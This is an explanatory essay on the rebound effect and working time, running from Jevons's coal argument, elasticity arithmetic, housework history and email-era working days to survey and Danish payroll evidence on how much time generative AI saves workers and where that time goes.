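Jevons feared that Britain would run out of cheap coal and lose its industrial lead. In *The Coal Question*, he argued that more efficient engines would increase coal use, because they make steam power cheaper, so more factories can afford it and they find more uses for it. He called the opposing view, that better engines would make the coal last, "wholly a confusion of ideas". Scottish ironmasters cut the coal they needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds, but their total coal use rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863.

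Economists now call this the rebound effect. An efficiency gain lowers the cost of something, people use more of it, and part or all of the expected saving disappears. Missemer (2012) traces the idea to Jevons's book, and many writers call cases like the Scottish one, where total use rises, the "Jevons paradox". It is unclear how much of the Scottish rise came from efficiency, because Britain was building railways in those years and would have bought far more iron anyway. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* quotes Keynes's 1936 judgment that the argument about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated".

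Jevons believed that using labour more efficiently increases demand for it, as with coal. He wrote that new machines put people out of work for a while, but that demand for the cheaper product then grows until there is more work than before. His example was the sewing machine, which he thought had hurt few seamstresses and raised the wages of many.

### Total hours after a productivity gain

Whether Jevons was right about labour depends on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Let A be the factor by which productivity in a task rises, so that A is 2 if an hour's work produces twice as much. Suppose the price falls in proportion, to 1/A of its old level. The elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is roughly the percentage by which customers buy more when the price falls by 1%. They now buy A^ε times as much, and each unit takes 1/A of the time it used to. Total hours therefore change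 by a factor of

A^ε × 1/A = A^(ε − 1).

Suppose a translation agency's clients order 100 documents a year, and each takes eight hours to translate, for a total of 800 hours. A program cuts the time per document to four hours, and the agency halves its rate.

| Elasticity of demand | Documents ordered | Total hours | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 566 | × 0.71 |
| 1 | 200 | 800 | × 1 |
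| 1.5 | 283 | 1,131 | × 1.41 |

If the price covers only the translators' wages, their total hours equal clients' total spending divided by the hourly wage. So after the price cut, translators' total hours rise or fall with the amount clients spend on translation. When the elasticity is 0.5, clients spend 29% less. They will probably spend the difference on something else, which gives other people work, so hours across the economy need not fall.

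The formula gives total hours in a task or an industry, which do not determine the length of anyone's working week. In the last row of the table, the agency needs 331 more hours of translation a year. It can hire someone part-time without lengthening anyone's week, or it can ask its current staff to work longer hours. Hiring takes time, so a surge of orders probably lengthens weeks first and adds jobs later.

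Hours also grow only if the price falls. If the agency keeps its old price per document, clients still order 100 documents and the work shrinks to 400 hours. A partial price cut may not be enough either. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 25% price cut raises orders to 154 documents, which take 616 hours, so the translators' work still falls by 23%.

The same arithmetic applies when the faster task is only part of what the customer pays for. Suppose translation makes up half the cost of publishing a foreign novel. Doubling the translator's speed then lowers the cost of the book by only a quarter, so the elasticity of demand for such books has to be above 2.4 before translators get more work. Many of the tasks that AI speeds up, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, are a small part of the cost of whatever a firm sells, so speeding them up will not bring in many customers. Inside the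 firm, though, a manager who pays nothing for extra reports may ask for more of them once each one takes an hour instead of a day.

### Cotton, steel and cars

The elasticity of demand can change greatly as a product gets cheaper. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used this to explain why employment in American manufacturing grew alongside productivity for decades and then collapsed. Over the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills kept hiring. In 1958, American weaving mills had more than 300,000 production workers and steel mills had more than 500,000. By 2011, they had 16,000 and 100,000. Imports explain some of the loss, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of it to technology and changing demand.

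His explanation is that people value some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for a first set of clothes but buy curtains only if cloth is cheap. When cloth is expensive, people go without it for most uses, so a lower price leads to many new purchases. Once it is very cheap, they already have nearly all the cloth they want, so further price cuts add few purchases. Bessen fitted this pattern to each industry's history to get what he calls very rough estimates of the elasticity at the beginning and end of the period. The table also shows the change in total hours that the formula implies if productivity rises by 10% and prices fall in proportion.

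| Industry | Early elasticity | Effect on hours | Late elasticity | Effect on hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | +11% | 0.02 (1995) | −9% |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | +27% | 0.16 (1982) | −8% |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | +73% | 0.15 (2007) | −8% |

The fitted curves follow the data very closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because prices and consumption moved mostly in one direction for a century or more. The timing is better evidence, since consumption began to grow quickly after particular inventions: the power loom reached American mills in 1814, the Bessemer process reached steelmakers in 1856 and Henry Ford started the assembly line in 1913. Bessen argues that rising incomes alone would not explain why consumption began to grow quickly at those times.

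The textile and steel industries added workers during much of the century in which the American full-time week fell from 69 hours to 47. Cheaper cloth and steel created a great deal of extra work, and employers hired more people to do it, each working a shorter week. An industry's total hours can therefore grow substantially while each worker's hours fall.

Bessen's argument applies to AI only if people continue to do part of each job. If a machine does the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no demand for workers. Full automation had been rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that disappeared mainly because of automation. In 2017 he expected AI to automate jobs only partially for the next ten or twenty years. Nearly ten years have passed, and AI can now do far more of many jobs than it could then, so that assumption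 is less safe.

Fast progress also satisfies unmet demand sooner. Bessen estimates that productivity in nineteenth-century cotton mills rose 3% a year, doubling in about 23 years, and the industry grew for generations before customers had enough cloth. If AI made software or legal advice ten times cheaper within a few years, those industries could go from adding workers to shedding them within one career. Nobody yet knows how much software or legal advice people would buy at those prices, and Bessen treats this elasticity of demand as something researchers will have to measure.

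### Laundry after the washing machine

Housework is probably the closest historical test of what individuals do with saved time, because the person who does the work keeps any time she saves, rather than losing it to an employer or customer. A clean shirt takes her mostly time rather than money, and a better machine reduces that time immediately.

American households acquired most of their machines between 1920 and 1960. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argues in *Less Work For Mother?*, an article for the magazine *Invention & Technology*, that full-time housewives worked 50 to 60 hours a week both before and after this change. They spent 5.8 hours a week on laundry in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

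Cowan gives two reasons. First, standards of cleanliness rose as machines made cleaning easier. Families that had beaten their rugs twice a year began to vacuum them every week, people changed their sheets and underwear more often, and by the 1980s the average housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had. Second, work moved from paid workers to housewives. Between 1910 and 1920, the number of household servants fell from 1.85 million to 1.41 million, while the number of households grew by a fifth. The washing machine then put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business, and the car put many delivery services out of business, so women drove to the shops, the school and the doctor.

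The rebound effect explains the higher standards but not the work that housewives took over from others. If a housewife takes over washing that a laundress used to do, her hours rise even though the two women together may spend less time on it. Figures for housewives alone therefore overstate the rebound.

The sociologist Joann Vanek's *Time Spent in Housework*, published in Scientific American in 1974, started the debate. Vanek compared diaries from the 1920s with newer ones and found that women without jobs spent as much time on housework as women had fifty years earlier, while women with jobs spent less. The 1920s diaries came mostly from middle-class homes, many of them on farms. The homemakers who kept them averaged slightly over 51 hours of housework a week, according to the National Agricultural Library's *USDA Time-Use Studies*.

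In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu replied that appliances did free women's time and that many women used it to take jobs. In their model, the new machines account for roughly half of the rise in married women's employment during the twentieth century. They cite a test from the 1940s in which a farm wife needed about eight and a half hours to wash and iron 38 pounds of laundry by hand, and under two and a half with electric machines. That test is consistent with the diaries if families wanted much more clean laundry. A woman whose machines made her three and a half times as fast would have had to wash and iron nearly four times as much to fill Cowan's 6.2 hours.

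Later diary research has contradicted Vanek. *Housework now takes much less time* (Gershuny and Harms, 2016) compares the original 1920s diaries with rural women's diaries from the next 85 years. Time spent cooking and cleaning fell continuously, partly offset by more childcare and shopping. Women's move into paid work and changes in family size explain little of the decline. Most of it came from changes in behavior among women in similar circumstances, which Gershuny and Harms attribute partly to appliances.

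*Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) combines diaries from many groups to cover the whole century. Prime-age women's home production fell by about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965 and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Men's rose by 13 hours a week over the century, and the average for the whole population rose slightly.

Ramey's dates make it hard to credit appliances alone for the fall in women's housework. Half of American households had the use of an electric washing machine by 1941, and 70% had a vacuum cleaner by 1960, but two thirds of the fall came after 1965. The share of married women in the labour force rose from a quarter in 1950 to half by 1980. Most plausibly, appliances cut the time needed to keep a house to a basic standard, and women used the time saved to keep a cleaner house until jobs gave them a better use for it.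 Cowan takes a similar view. She thinks women took jobs because they needed the money, and that appliances let them combine paid work with housework without ruining their health.

Little of the time that women saved at home became leisure. In the figures that Crafts cites, paid work took up most of the hours they saved between 1930 and 1970. Childcare also took more time. In *Time for the family*, Gershuny (1997) found that British parents' childcare time had doubled since 1961, and that mothers with full-time jobs in 1995 spent more time on it than mothers without jobs had in 1961. Parents surely wanted to spend some of that time.

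### ChatGPT at home

The sociologist Allison Daminger, in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, compares current hopes for AI in household planning with the promises advertisers once made for appliances. Early evidence on AI's effects comes from *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), which studied browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Comscore, a company that measures web audiences, collects these records from volunteers. The economists used a language model to help sort websites into leisure sites, such as Facebook and Twitch, and productive ones, such as search engines, shops and school platforms. By the end of 2024, 16.3% of the households had used ChatGPT on these computers.

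Comparing users with non-users would mislead. Someone who loses her job may start using ChatGPT for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, without the one causing the other. Blank and colleagues therefore needed an instrument, something that made some households more likely to adopt ChatGPT but did not otherwise affect how their browsing changed. They used how much of each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, was on sites like Wikipedia and Quizlet, whose main functions a chatbot can perform or assist. A typical difference (one standard deviation) in this measure made a household 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 among households with similar ages and incomes in the same metropolitan area.

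By this method, adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about 4.5-fold and left the time spent on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, unchanged. People mostly used the chatbot for tasks, since about 80% of their browsing in the half-hours around ChatGPT use was on productive sites. They spent a smaller share of their time on search and news and a larger share on games. Blank and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176% more efficient and that households took the benefit as leisure.

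The size of the leisure effect is hard to believe because ChatGPT took up only 0.4% of all browsing time at the end of 2024. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from about 1.1 times as much leisure browsing to about 18 times. The estimate for productive time is too imprecise to show that it was unchanged, since the margin of error covers anything from a fall of nearly two thirds to almost a threefold rise. The instrument has a possible weakness too, because a household with teenagers on school websites in 2021 may have had none by 2024. However, the economists control for the types of site each household used and find no difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT came out.

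Taken at face value, the result shows that productive time online did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have come from elsewhere, such as television, sleep, offline chores or the phone. The data do not cover phones or offline activity, so a person who moved her evening scrolling from a phone to a laptop would appear to have gained leisure. Schubert's explanation, in UCLA Anderson Review's *Household Use of AI Yields Bigger Productivity Gains Than Seen by Business*, is that time online becomes more attractive overall. The economists estimate that people who spend that much more time online would normally do nearly three times as much productive browsing, and they attribute the lack of an increase to greater efficiency. But if the efficiency gain is real and productive time stayed the same, households got about twice as many searches, applications and homework problems done. In that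 case, they used all the time the chatbot saved to do more tasks, much as earlier generations did with the time saved on laundry.

### When saved time fills up again

Some tasks have a natural limit. A household files one tax return a year, so if software halves the work, the household keeps the time saved. Laundry, cleaning, research and correspondence have no such limit, and people tend to raise their standards as the work gets easier. Higher standards are hard to resist alone, because a clean shirt every day is expected once everybody else at the office wears one. The same may happen with job applications. If chatbots let every applicant send a carefully tailored letter, sending one no longer gives anyone an advantage, but leaving it out still hurts an applicant's chances.

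When a tool lets people do work they used to pay a specialist for, that work also fills the time they save. A manager who makes her own slides with AI instead of hiring a designer may work longer, even though the slides take less total time than when the two worked on them together. Some workers who use chatbots report taking on new tasks.

How much people work also depends on what else they could do with their time. American women seem to have cut their housework fastest once they had paid jobs to go to, and if Blank and colleagues are right, games and video are now attractive enough to pull people away from other things. At home, people can stop when the work is good enough and do something they prefer, but an employee on a fixed 40-hour week usually cannot. If AI saves her an hour, her employer has already paid for that hour and can give her other work.

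## How email, phones and remote work changed the working day

Email, and later phones that could receive it, let employers, clients and colleagues reach employees outside paid hours. Employees' contracts did not change, but they began to answer messages at dinner, on the train and in bed. The best measurements of how people spend their time give little support to the common view that the working day keeps getting longer, although they miss part of what happened.

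### Why evening messages multiply

Sending a message takes less effort than dealing with it, and the recipients do that second part. Suppose that one evening, each person on a ten-person team writes a message to the other nine. If writing a message takes one minute and reading and answering one takes two, each person chooses to spend one minute but ends up spending nineteen, even if nobody wanted a long evening.

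Firms have little reason to stop after-hours email to salaried office staff, because a salaried worker costs the same whether or not she answers. A worker on an hourly wage can, at least in principle, charge for answering email at 9 p.m., so her manager may wait until morning to write.

People also compare reply times. If one lawyer in a firm answers clients within ten minutes at night, a colleague who replies the next morning, which used to be normal, starts to look slow. So she begins checking her phone in the evening too, and her quick replies raise what clients expect of everyone else.

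Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates (2013), in *The Autonomy Paradox*, found that mobile email gave the individual professionals they studied flexibility, peace of mind and control over whom they dealt with and when, in the short term. But using it also raised what colleagues and clients expected of them, and they found it harder and harder to stop working. They ended up with less independence, though they described being able to work anywhere as a sign of it.

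*CrackBerries*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, dates from the years when the BlackBerry, a pocket device for email, had about two million users. It drew on 69 interviews of between half an hour and two hours, with all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 other investment professionals and 8 spouses. The users said the device reduced stress, because they could watch what was happening at work and catch problems early, and they did not think of it as a leash. The spouses were less enthusiastic. The users also expected other people to read their messages within hours and felt growing pressure to be available themselves, but they did not connect that pressure with their own use of the device. People who think the pressure comes from somewhere else have little reason to ease it by replying more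 slowly.

These were well-paid people in businesses where clients expect attention, and interviews are better evidence of how people feel than of how long they work. The effect also depends on the group. Mazmanian's doctoral thesis, *Understanding the BlackBerry*, followed the in-house lawyers and travelling sales staff of a footwear and clothing company for more than three years after the devices arrived. The lawyers used constant access in ways that constrained one another, while the sales staff gained independence and personal time. Mazmanian attributes the difference to what each group believed clients, colleagues and bosses expected, and to how well constant availability fitted their idea of the job.

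### Hours, span and interruptions

Arguments about the "always-on" day often mix up how long people work, the span from when they start to when they finish, and how often work interrupts the rest of their time. Suppose a woman works from nine to five with an hour for lunch, which is seven hours of work over a span of eight. She then starts leaving at four to collect her children and makes up the hour between nine and ten at night. She still works seven hours, but the span is now thirteen. If she instead stays until five and answers ten messages spread between six and ten, at two minutes each, she adds only twenty minutes of work, but the span is again thirteen hours and she hardly has an uninterrupted half-hour all evening.

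Office software records the first and last message of the day but not what a person did between them, so its data show the span of the working day well but are a poor measure of hours worked. The best-known study of such data covers the lockdowns of spring 2020. A company that licenses email and calendar software gave researchers records covering 3,143,270 users at 21,478 firms in 16 large cities in North America, Europe and the Middle East. The researchers compared the eight weeks before each city's lockdown with the eight weeks after it.

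The average working day, measured from the first email sent or meeting attended to the last, grew by 48.5 minutes, or 8.2%, which implies a rise from just under ten hours to a little over ten and a half. People had 13% more meetings, but the meetings were 20% shorter, so people spent about 19 fewer minutes a day in them.

The records cannot show whether people worked an extra 48 minutes, though many read the longer span that way. Emails sent after business hours rose by only 0.63 per person per day. Someone who used to finish at six and now sends one last email at seven has added an hour to her span and perhaps two minutes to her work. Or she may have spent the hour writing a report, which these data would not include. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of remote work from those of the rest of the emergency, since every city in it locked down and many parents were teaching their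 children at home during the day.

### Where the commute went

Working from home is also a useful test of what people do with saved time, because the amount saved is known. Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues (2023), in *Time Savings when Working from Home*, surveyed full-time workers in 27 countries in 2021 and early 2022. Those who had worked mainly from home saved an average of 72 minutes of commuting a day. They reported giving 40% of that time (about 29 minutes) to their jobs, 34% to leisure and 11% to caring for children or relatives. The share given to work was 53% in Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan and 31% in Germany and Spain. Americans saved 55 minutes and reported giving 42% of it to work.

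Studies based on time diaries reached a different result from the survey. *What Have Workers Done with the Time Freed up by Commuting Less?*, a 2022 post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, found that Americans had spent the time on leisure and sleep and that their working hours had fallen. *How did the remote work revolution change our work and leisure time?* (Pabilonia and Vernon, 2025) compared more than 13,000 American diaries from 2017–18 and 2023–24. Working at home saved about 55 minutes of commuting a day, the same as in the survey. In the later diaries, women working at home did as many paid hours as women who went to a workplace, while men working at home did fewer than men who went to one. The men working at home spread the saved time over leisure, housework, childcare and sleep, while the women put most of it into housework and childcare.

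Foliano, Riley and Brown (2026), in *The Changing Nature of Work*, found a similar pattern in British diaries from 2020 to 2025. Remote workers did less paid work than people on site and spent over an hour less a day commuting. They slept more, did more unpaid work and caring, and spent more time on leisure that was good for their health. They also enjoyed their working time less and thought they got less done in it.

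The wording of the survey probably explains much of the disagreement. Aksoy and colleagues asked people to divide the time saved by not commuting between six activities. Two of the six were kinds of paid work, and none was sleep. The question also didn't ask about the rest of the day. A man who starts work at 8.15 instead of sitting in traffic can truthfully say that he works during his old commute, but a diary would also show if he took a longer lunch and stopped at half past four.

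The diaries also have a weakness, because they compare different people, and those who work from home chose or were offered that arrangement. Pabilonia and Vernon adjust for occupation, industry, education and family, and a further statistical check suggests that this selection does not explain their results. The diaries are still the better guide to total hours.

In the American diaries, fully remote workers did 0.7 to 0.9 fewer paid hours a day than on-site workers in 2017–18, but by 2023–24 the gap had nearly gone. This doesn't show that remote work lengthens hours, because the group of remote workers had changed. Before the pandemic, only 2 to 3% of employees were fully remote, and many of them worked part-time. By 2023–24, 10% of male employees and 14% of female employees were fully remote, including many with ordinary full-time jobs. On-site workers had also cut their hours a little.

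### What happened to the average working day

The United States has collected time-use diaries every year since 2003, a period that covers the spread of smartphones and then of remote work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2005), employed people worked an average of 7.6 hours on the days they worked in 2004. The bureau's figure for 2025 is 7.66 hours, about four minutes more. The other figures in the table come from the bureau's *Time-Use Survey* (2004), *Time spent at work in 2004* and *American Time Use Survey* (2026).

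| Employed Americans | 2004 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked, on days worked | 7.6 | 7.66 |
| Share working on an average weekday | 83% | 81% |
| Share working on an average weekend day | 33% | 30% |
| Share doing some work at home, on days worked | about 20% (2003) | 35% |

Far more people work at home than twenty years ago, but the average working day is almost exactly as long, and slightly fewer people work at weekends. Much weekend work has little to do with phones or laptops. On the weekend days they worked in 2025, people whose education ended with high school averaged 6.4 hours, and people with a degree averaged 4.0.

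The claim about the span of the working day doesn't hold up well either. Pabilonia and Vernon find that the span of days worked at home was shorter in 2023–24 than before the pandemic, as people worked less in the evening and more between eight and five. The share of all work that Americans do on weekday evenings, at night and at weekends fell between 2003 and 2024. They cite the economists Jeff Biddle and Daniel Hamermesh, who trace the move away from evening and night work back to 1973 and find that it sped up after the pandemic. The longer span of spring 2020 therefore looks specific to the lockdowns.

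An average can hide longer days for some people. Pabilonia and Vernon also look at days when people work both at a workplace and at home, mostly because they take work home to finish. People work longer on those days, and women in particular work on into the evening. Such days made up 11% of men's working days and 10% of women's in 2023–24, a slightly smaller share than before the pandemic.

Data from office software give a gloomier picture. Microsoft reported in 2025 that meetings starting after 8 p.m. had risen by 16% in a year. It also reported that, among the fifth of users who received the most messages, a meeting, email or chat message interrupted each person every two minutes during core hours. Microsoft sells an AI assistant that it recommends as a remedy, so it gains from making the problem look large. Its data may still be accurate, but late meetings are a small part of all work,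 and they can become more common while evening work as a whole declines.

The diaries can't settle the part of the claim about interruptions. Interviewers for the American survey record one main activity at a time, so a woman who checks her email while watching television is recorded as watching television. If she does this twenty times a day for a minute each time, the survey misses twenty minutes of work, about 4% of an average working day. Working time could have risen by that much since 2004 without the increase appearing in the table. The change in hours would be small, though it might matter a good deal to how rested she feels. Home life also interrupts work done at home. Pabilonia and Vernon (2022) found that mothers working from home had more interrupted working days than other workers.

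### Laws on the right to disconnect

Several governments have responded with a "right to disconnect", but their rules differ considerably. Since 2017, French companies with at least fifty employees have had to negotiate with unions over how staff can disconnect from digital tools. If they reach no agreement, the employer must write a charter after consulting staff representatives. The law does not ban evening email or set a cutoff time for it. Ontario's requirement is weaker still, as employers with 25 or more staff must have a written policy but can decide what it says.

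Australia gave employees a right to disconnect in August 2024 and extended it to those at businesses with fewer than fifteen employees a year later. An employee may refuse to monitor, read or answer messages outside her working hours unless the refusal is unreasonable. Whether it is unreasonable depends on why the employer got in touch, how disruptive the contact is, whether she is paid to be available, how senior she is and what her family circumstances are. If the two sides cannot settle a dispute, either can go to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. Portugal instead puts the duty on employers, who must not contact staff during rest periods except in emergencies.

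Portugal's approach of limiting senders fits the interview evidence better than a right to refuse messages. A lawyer who uses that right still looks slow beside a colleague who answers, so she may well not use it. A limit on senders applies to the whole team, so nobody falls behind by respecting it. But it does not help much when the message comes from a client, or from a colleague who is only trying to be useful.

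There is little good evidence on whether any of these laws shorten working hours, and it would be hard to get. French firms with generous agreements may be firms where people already went home on time, and time diaries tend to miss the brief evening messages that the laws are meant to reduce. A large effect on hours would also be surprising, because the average working day had not become longer, at least in the United States. The laws are more likely to give workers quieter evenings, which data on working hours don't capture.

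### When work is possible at any moment

This history gives some reason to doubt that AI will lengthen the working day merely by making work possible at any time. Portable email also did that, and people mostly used the freedom to move work around. AI is likely to change the span of the working day before it changes the number of hours worked. Software records will show the change in span first, so early reports based on them will probably overstate the extra work. The effect should also vary between jobs, and be largest where pay does not depend on hours and a client or colleague is waiting for the result.

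Email conversations slow down at night because the other person goes to bed, but a chatbot or coding program responds at any hour, so someone who wants to keep working at midnight can still get replies. A program also doesn't need an answer before morning, whereas much of the pressure that Mazmanian and colleagues found came from people who didn't want to wait. That pressure could return once managers know how much an employee can get done overnight. The BlackBerry users felt in control even as the expectations around them were rising, so asking people in the first year or two whether AI gives them more freedom may not reveal much about what their colleagues and managers will later expect.

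## How much time AI saves at work and where it goes

In the second quarter of 2026, 39% of American workers used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request) for their jobs in a given week. They estimated that it saved them a little over two hours each. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 2.2% of working hours, or about 52 minutes of a 40-hour week. There is little sign that people worked shorter hours as a result.

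### What American workers report

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, have tracked the time AI saves at work since late 2024 through a quarterly online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. Respondents who used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week report how many hours they worked and estimate how many more they would have needed without it "to complete the same amount of work". They choose the estimate from bands that run from less than one hour to more than four. The economists define time savings as the ratio of these extra hours to the hours people worked.

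The series counts workers who did not use AI as saving no time, because it is meant to describe all work. Without them, the average would stay at around 5% even if only a few thousand people in the country used AI. Zero is not quite right for every non-user, since a colleague who uses a chatbot may send them a clearer brief, or a longer and worse one. The error is probably small, though.

| Quarter | Share of all work hours saved | Minutes in a 40-hour week |
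|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 1.41% | 34 |
| Q1 2025 | 1.62% | 39 |
| Q2 2025 | 1.81% | 43 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.75% | 42 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.00% | 48 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.16% | 52 |
| Q2 2026 | 2.17% | 52 |

Most of the increase came from new users. In late 2024, 27% of workers had used AI for their jobs in the previous week, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), by the same three economists. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* puts the share at 39.2% by the second quarter of 2026. Dividing the total time saved by the share of users gives an average saving per user of about 5.2% of work hours in late 2024 and 5.5% in the second quarter of 2026. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that the hours a typical user spends with AI at work have stayed flat since November 2024.

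Time savings vary widely. In a November 2024 survey reported in the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025), a third of users thought AI had saved them an hour or less that week, and a fifth thought it had saved four hours or more. Across whole occupations, people in computing and mathematics saved 2.5% of their hours, and people in personal services saved 0.4%.

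The answers are believable as a measure of speed. By mid-2026, workers were using AI during 6.3% of their working hours and saving 2.17% of their total hours, so in an hour with AI they did what would have taken about an hour and 20 minutes without it. This gain is close to the average in controlled experiments.

The number of users is less certain. The Washington Times (2026) reports that only one in four workers used generative AI on the job in the Federal Reserve's October 2025 household survey. If that share is right and each user saved 5.5% of their hours, the total saving would be about 1.4% of all hours worked.

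### Why two saved hours are not a shorter week

Suppose a woman worked 40 hours last week and says she would have needed 42 to do the same work without AI. She probably worked 40 hours before she had AI too and got a little less done, so her answer doesn't mean that her week got shorter. Even if she had worked 50 hours last week, she could still truthfully report that AI saved her two.

The imagined week can also include work that she would never have done by hand. If a chatbot writes up a meeting that nobody used to minute, she may count the hour it would have taken her to type the minutes, even though nobody spent that hour before. The rebound effect then appears in the data as a saving. The answer bands also start at "less than one hour", so workers whom AI slowed down cannot report it.

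Some real time savings may not reach the employer. The St. Louis Fed economists warn that if managers don't know a task now takes half as long, staff may keep the difference as on-the-job leisure, meaning slack or breaks within the paid day. Neither output nor the hours in payroll data would then change.

### Danish workers and their payroll records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could compare what workers said about AI with what their employers paid them for. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers to take a survey through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. About 25,000 answered each time. Most of the results come from the 2024 answers, which cover workers at 7,000 workplaces.

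All the workers were in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, meaning chatbots could speed up at least some of their tasks, whether or not anyone was using them. They were accountants, customer support specialists, financial advisers, human resources staff, IT support specialists, journalists, lawyers, marketing staff, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard linked each person's answers to a government register of monthly earnings and hours in every Danish job up to December 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT.

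At the end of 2024, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and users without such encouragement earned 4% more. Both groups had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed, so these gaps don't measure the effect of chatbots on earnings. The economists therefore used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

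Suppose users averaged 150 recorded hours a month in November 2022 and 151 two years later, while non-users went from 146 to 147. At the end, users work four hours more. They also worked four hours more at the start. Both groups added one hour, so the estimated effect of chatbots is

(151 − 150) − (147 − 146) = 0.

The method assumes that without chatbots the two groups' hours would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but the registers show whether the groups followed the same trend before November 2022. Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster, so Humlum and Vestergaard subtracted that earlier trend in their main estimates. They also compared only people in the same occupation and adjusted for age, sex and experience.

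The estimated effects on recorded hours, earnings and hourly wages were about zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. In the usual Danish full-time week of 37 hours, 2% is about 44 minutes. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations, though the estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

The 2% margin could hide a real change in hours, because "users" include everyone who had ever used a chatbot for work. In workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one, but only 7% did so daily. If a typical user saved only 2% of her time, she could have worked 2% fewer hours without the study detecting it. The results for heavy users are more persuasive. People who used chatbots every day, and people who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no change in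 hours either. An hour a day is over 13% of a 37-hour week, so if they had taken even half of it as shorter paid hours, the drop should have been visible.

Difference-in-differences also misses anything that affects both groups equally. If chatbots led Danish firms to send everyone home early on Fridays, users and non-users would lose the same hours and the estimate would still be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such effects by comparing entire workplaces and occupations. The 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark before and after chatbots arrived, so their hours did not fall relative to those of other occupations.

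Like other payroll records, the registers can also miss changes in the hours salaried people actually work. A salaried marketing manager is recorded as working 37 hours whether she stops at three on Friday or writes copy until ten at night, so the zero effect could reflect more slack or more unpaid overtime. Time diaries should pick up both, but Jiang and co-authors used American diaries and found that workers more exposed to AI now work longer days.

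### Saved time went mostly into other work

The Danish survey also asked users what they did with the time they saved, and allowed more than one answer. 85% said they had moved time to other tasks, about 30% had spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% had taken extra breaks or leisure. The last figure could well be too low, since people may be reluctant to admit slacking in an official survey. But the true figure would have to be several times higher for breaks to be as common a use of saved time as other tasks.

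Chatbots also created work. Where employers did nothing to promote them, about 8% of users had taken on new tasks as a result, and about another 5% were doing more of their existing tasks. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them or offered training, 17 or 18% of users had new tasks. Roughly two fifths of the new AI-related tasks involved producing material, such as drafting product descriptions and correcting the prompts. Over a third involved checking what AI had produced or whether people were using it properly, and about a quarter involved fitting it into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use.

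About 4% of non-users also reported new work because of chatbots, as did 10% of teachers who had never used one. Much of the teachers' new work was checking whether pupils had written their own homework. AI has so far added to these teachers' work, but the American series records the effect as zero.

The new tasks may take less time later, because firms write an AI policy once and staff get quicker at checking. But some checking is likely to last as long as employers hold a person responsible for the result, and it grows with the amount of material AI produces.

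### Why pay has not followed

Higher pay may lead people to work less (the income effect), but so far AI has not raised pay for the people who use it in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings, even among daily users, workers who thought they saved over an hour a day, or workers with new AI-related tasks. Software developers and marketing staff reported large time savings and negotiate their own pay, but they gained no more in earnings than teachers, whose pay depends on collective agreements.

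Economic theory gives some reason to expect pay to rise. If a tool makes a worker more productive and she could use it equally well at another firm, a rival should be willing to pay her more, and her own employer should have to match the offer. Most of the Danish workers negotiate their pay every year, so they had chances to ask for a raise.

Pay may have stayed flat because employers do not reward gains they cannot see or did not ask for. That could explain flat pay among workers who use chatbots on their own initiative, but pay was also flat at firms that promoted chatbots. Workers may accept the same pay because they enjoy having an easier job. The savings may also be smaller than people believe, since workers in experiments have overestimated their gains from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that exaggeration is the full explanation, because the workers themselves said that chatbots had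 not changed their earnings.

The exception is people who changed occupation. By December 2024, users were working more in newly entered occupations than non-users, by an average of about 4% of a full-time job. Those who switched had earnings growth 12 percentage points higher than other employed Danes. Some of that gain would surely have come without a chatbot, because people often change occupation to earn more. But users were no more likely than others to switch before November 2022, which suggests that AI played some part. If chatbots help people do jobs they lacked the expertise for, AI may raise pay mainly when workers change occupation, and the effect will build up slowly.

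### Korean workers and on-the-job leisure

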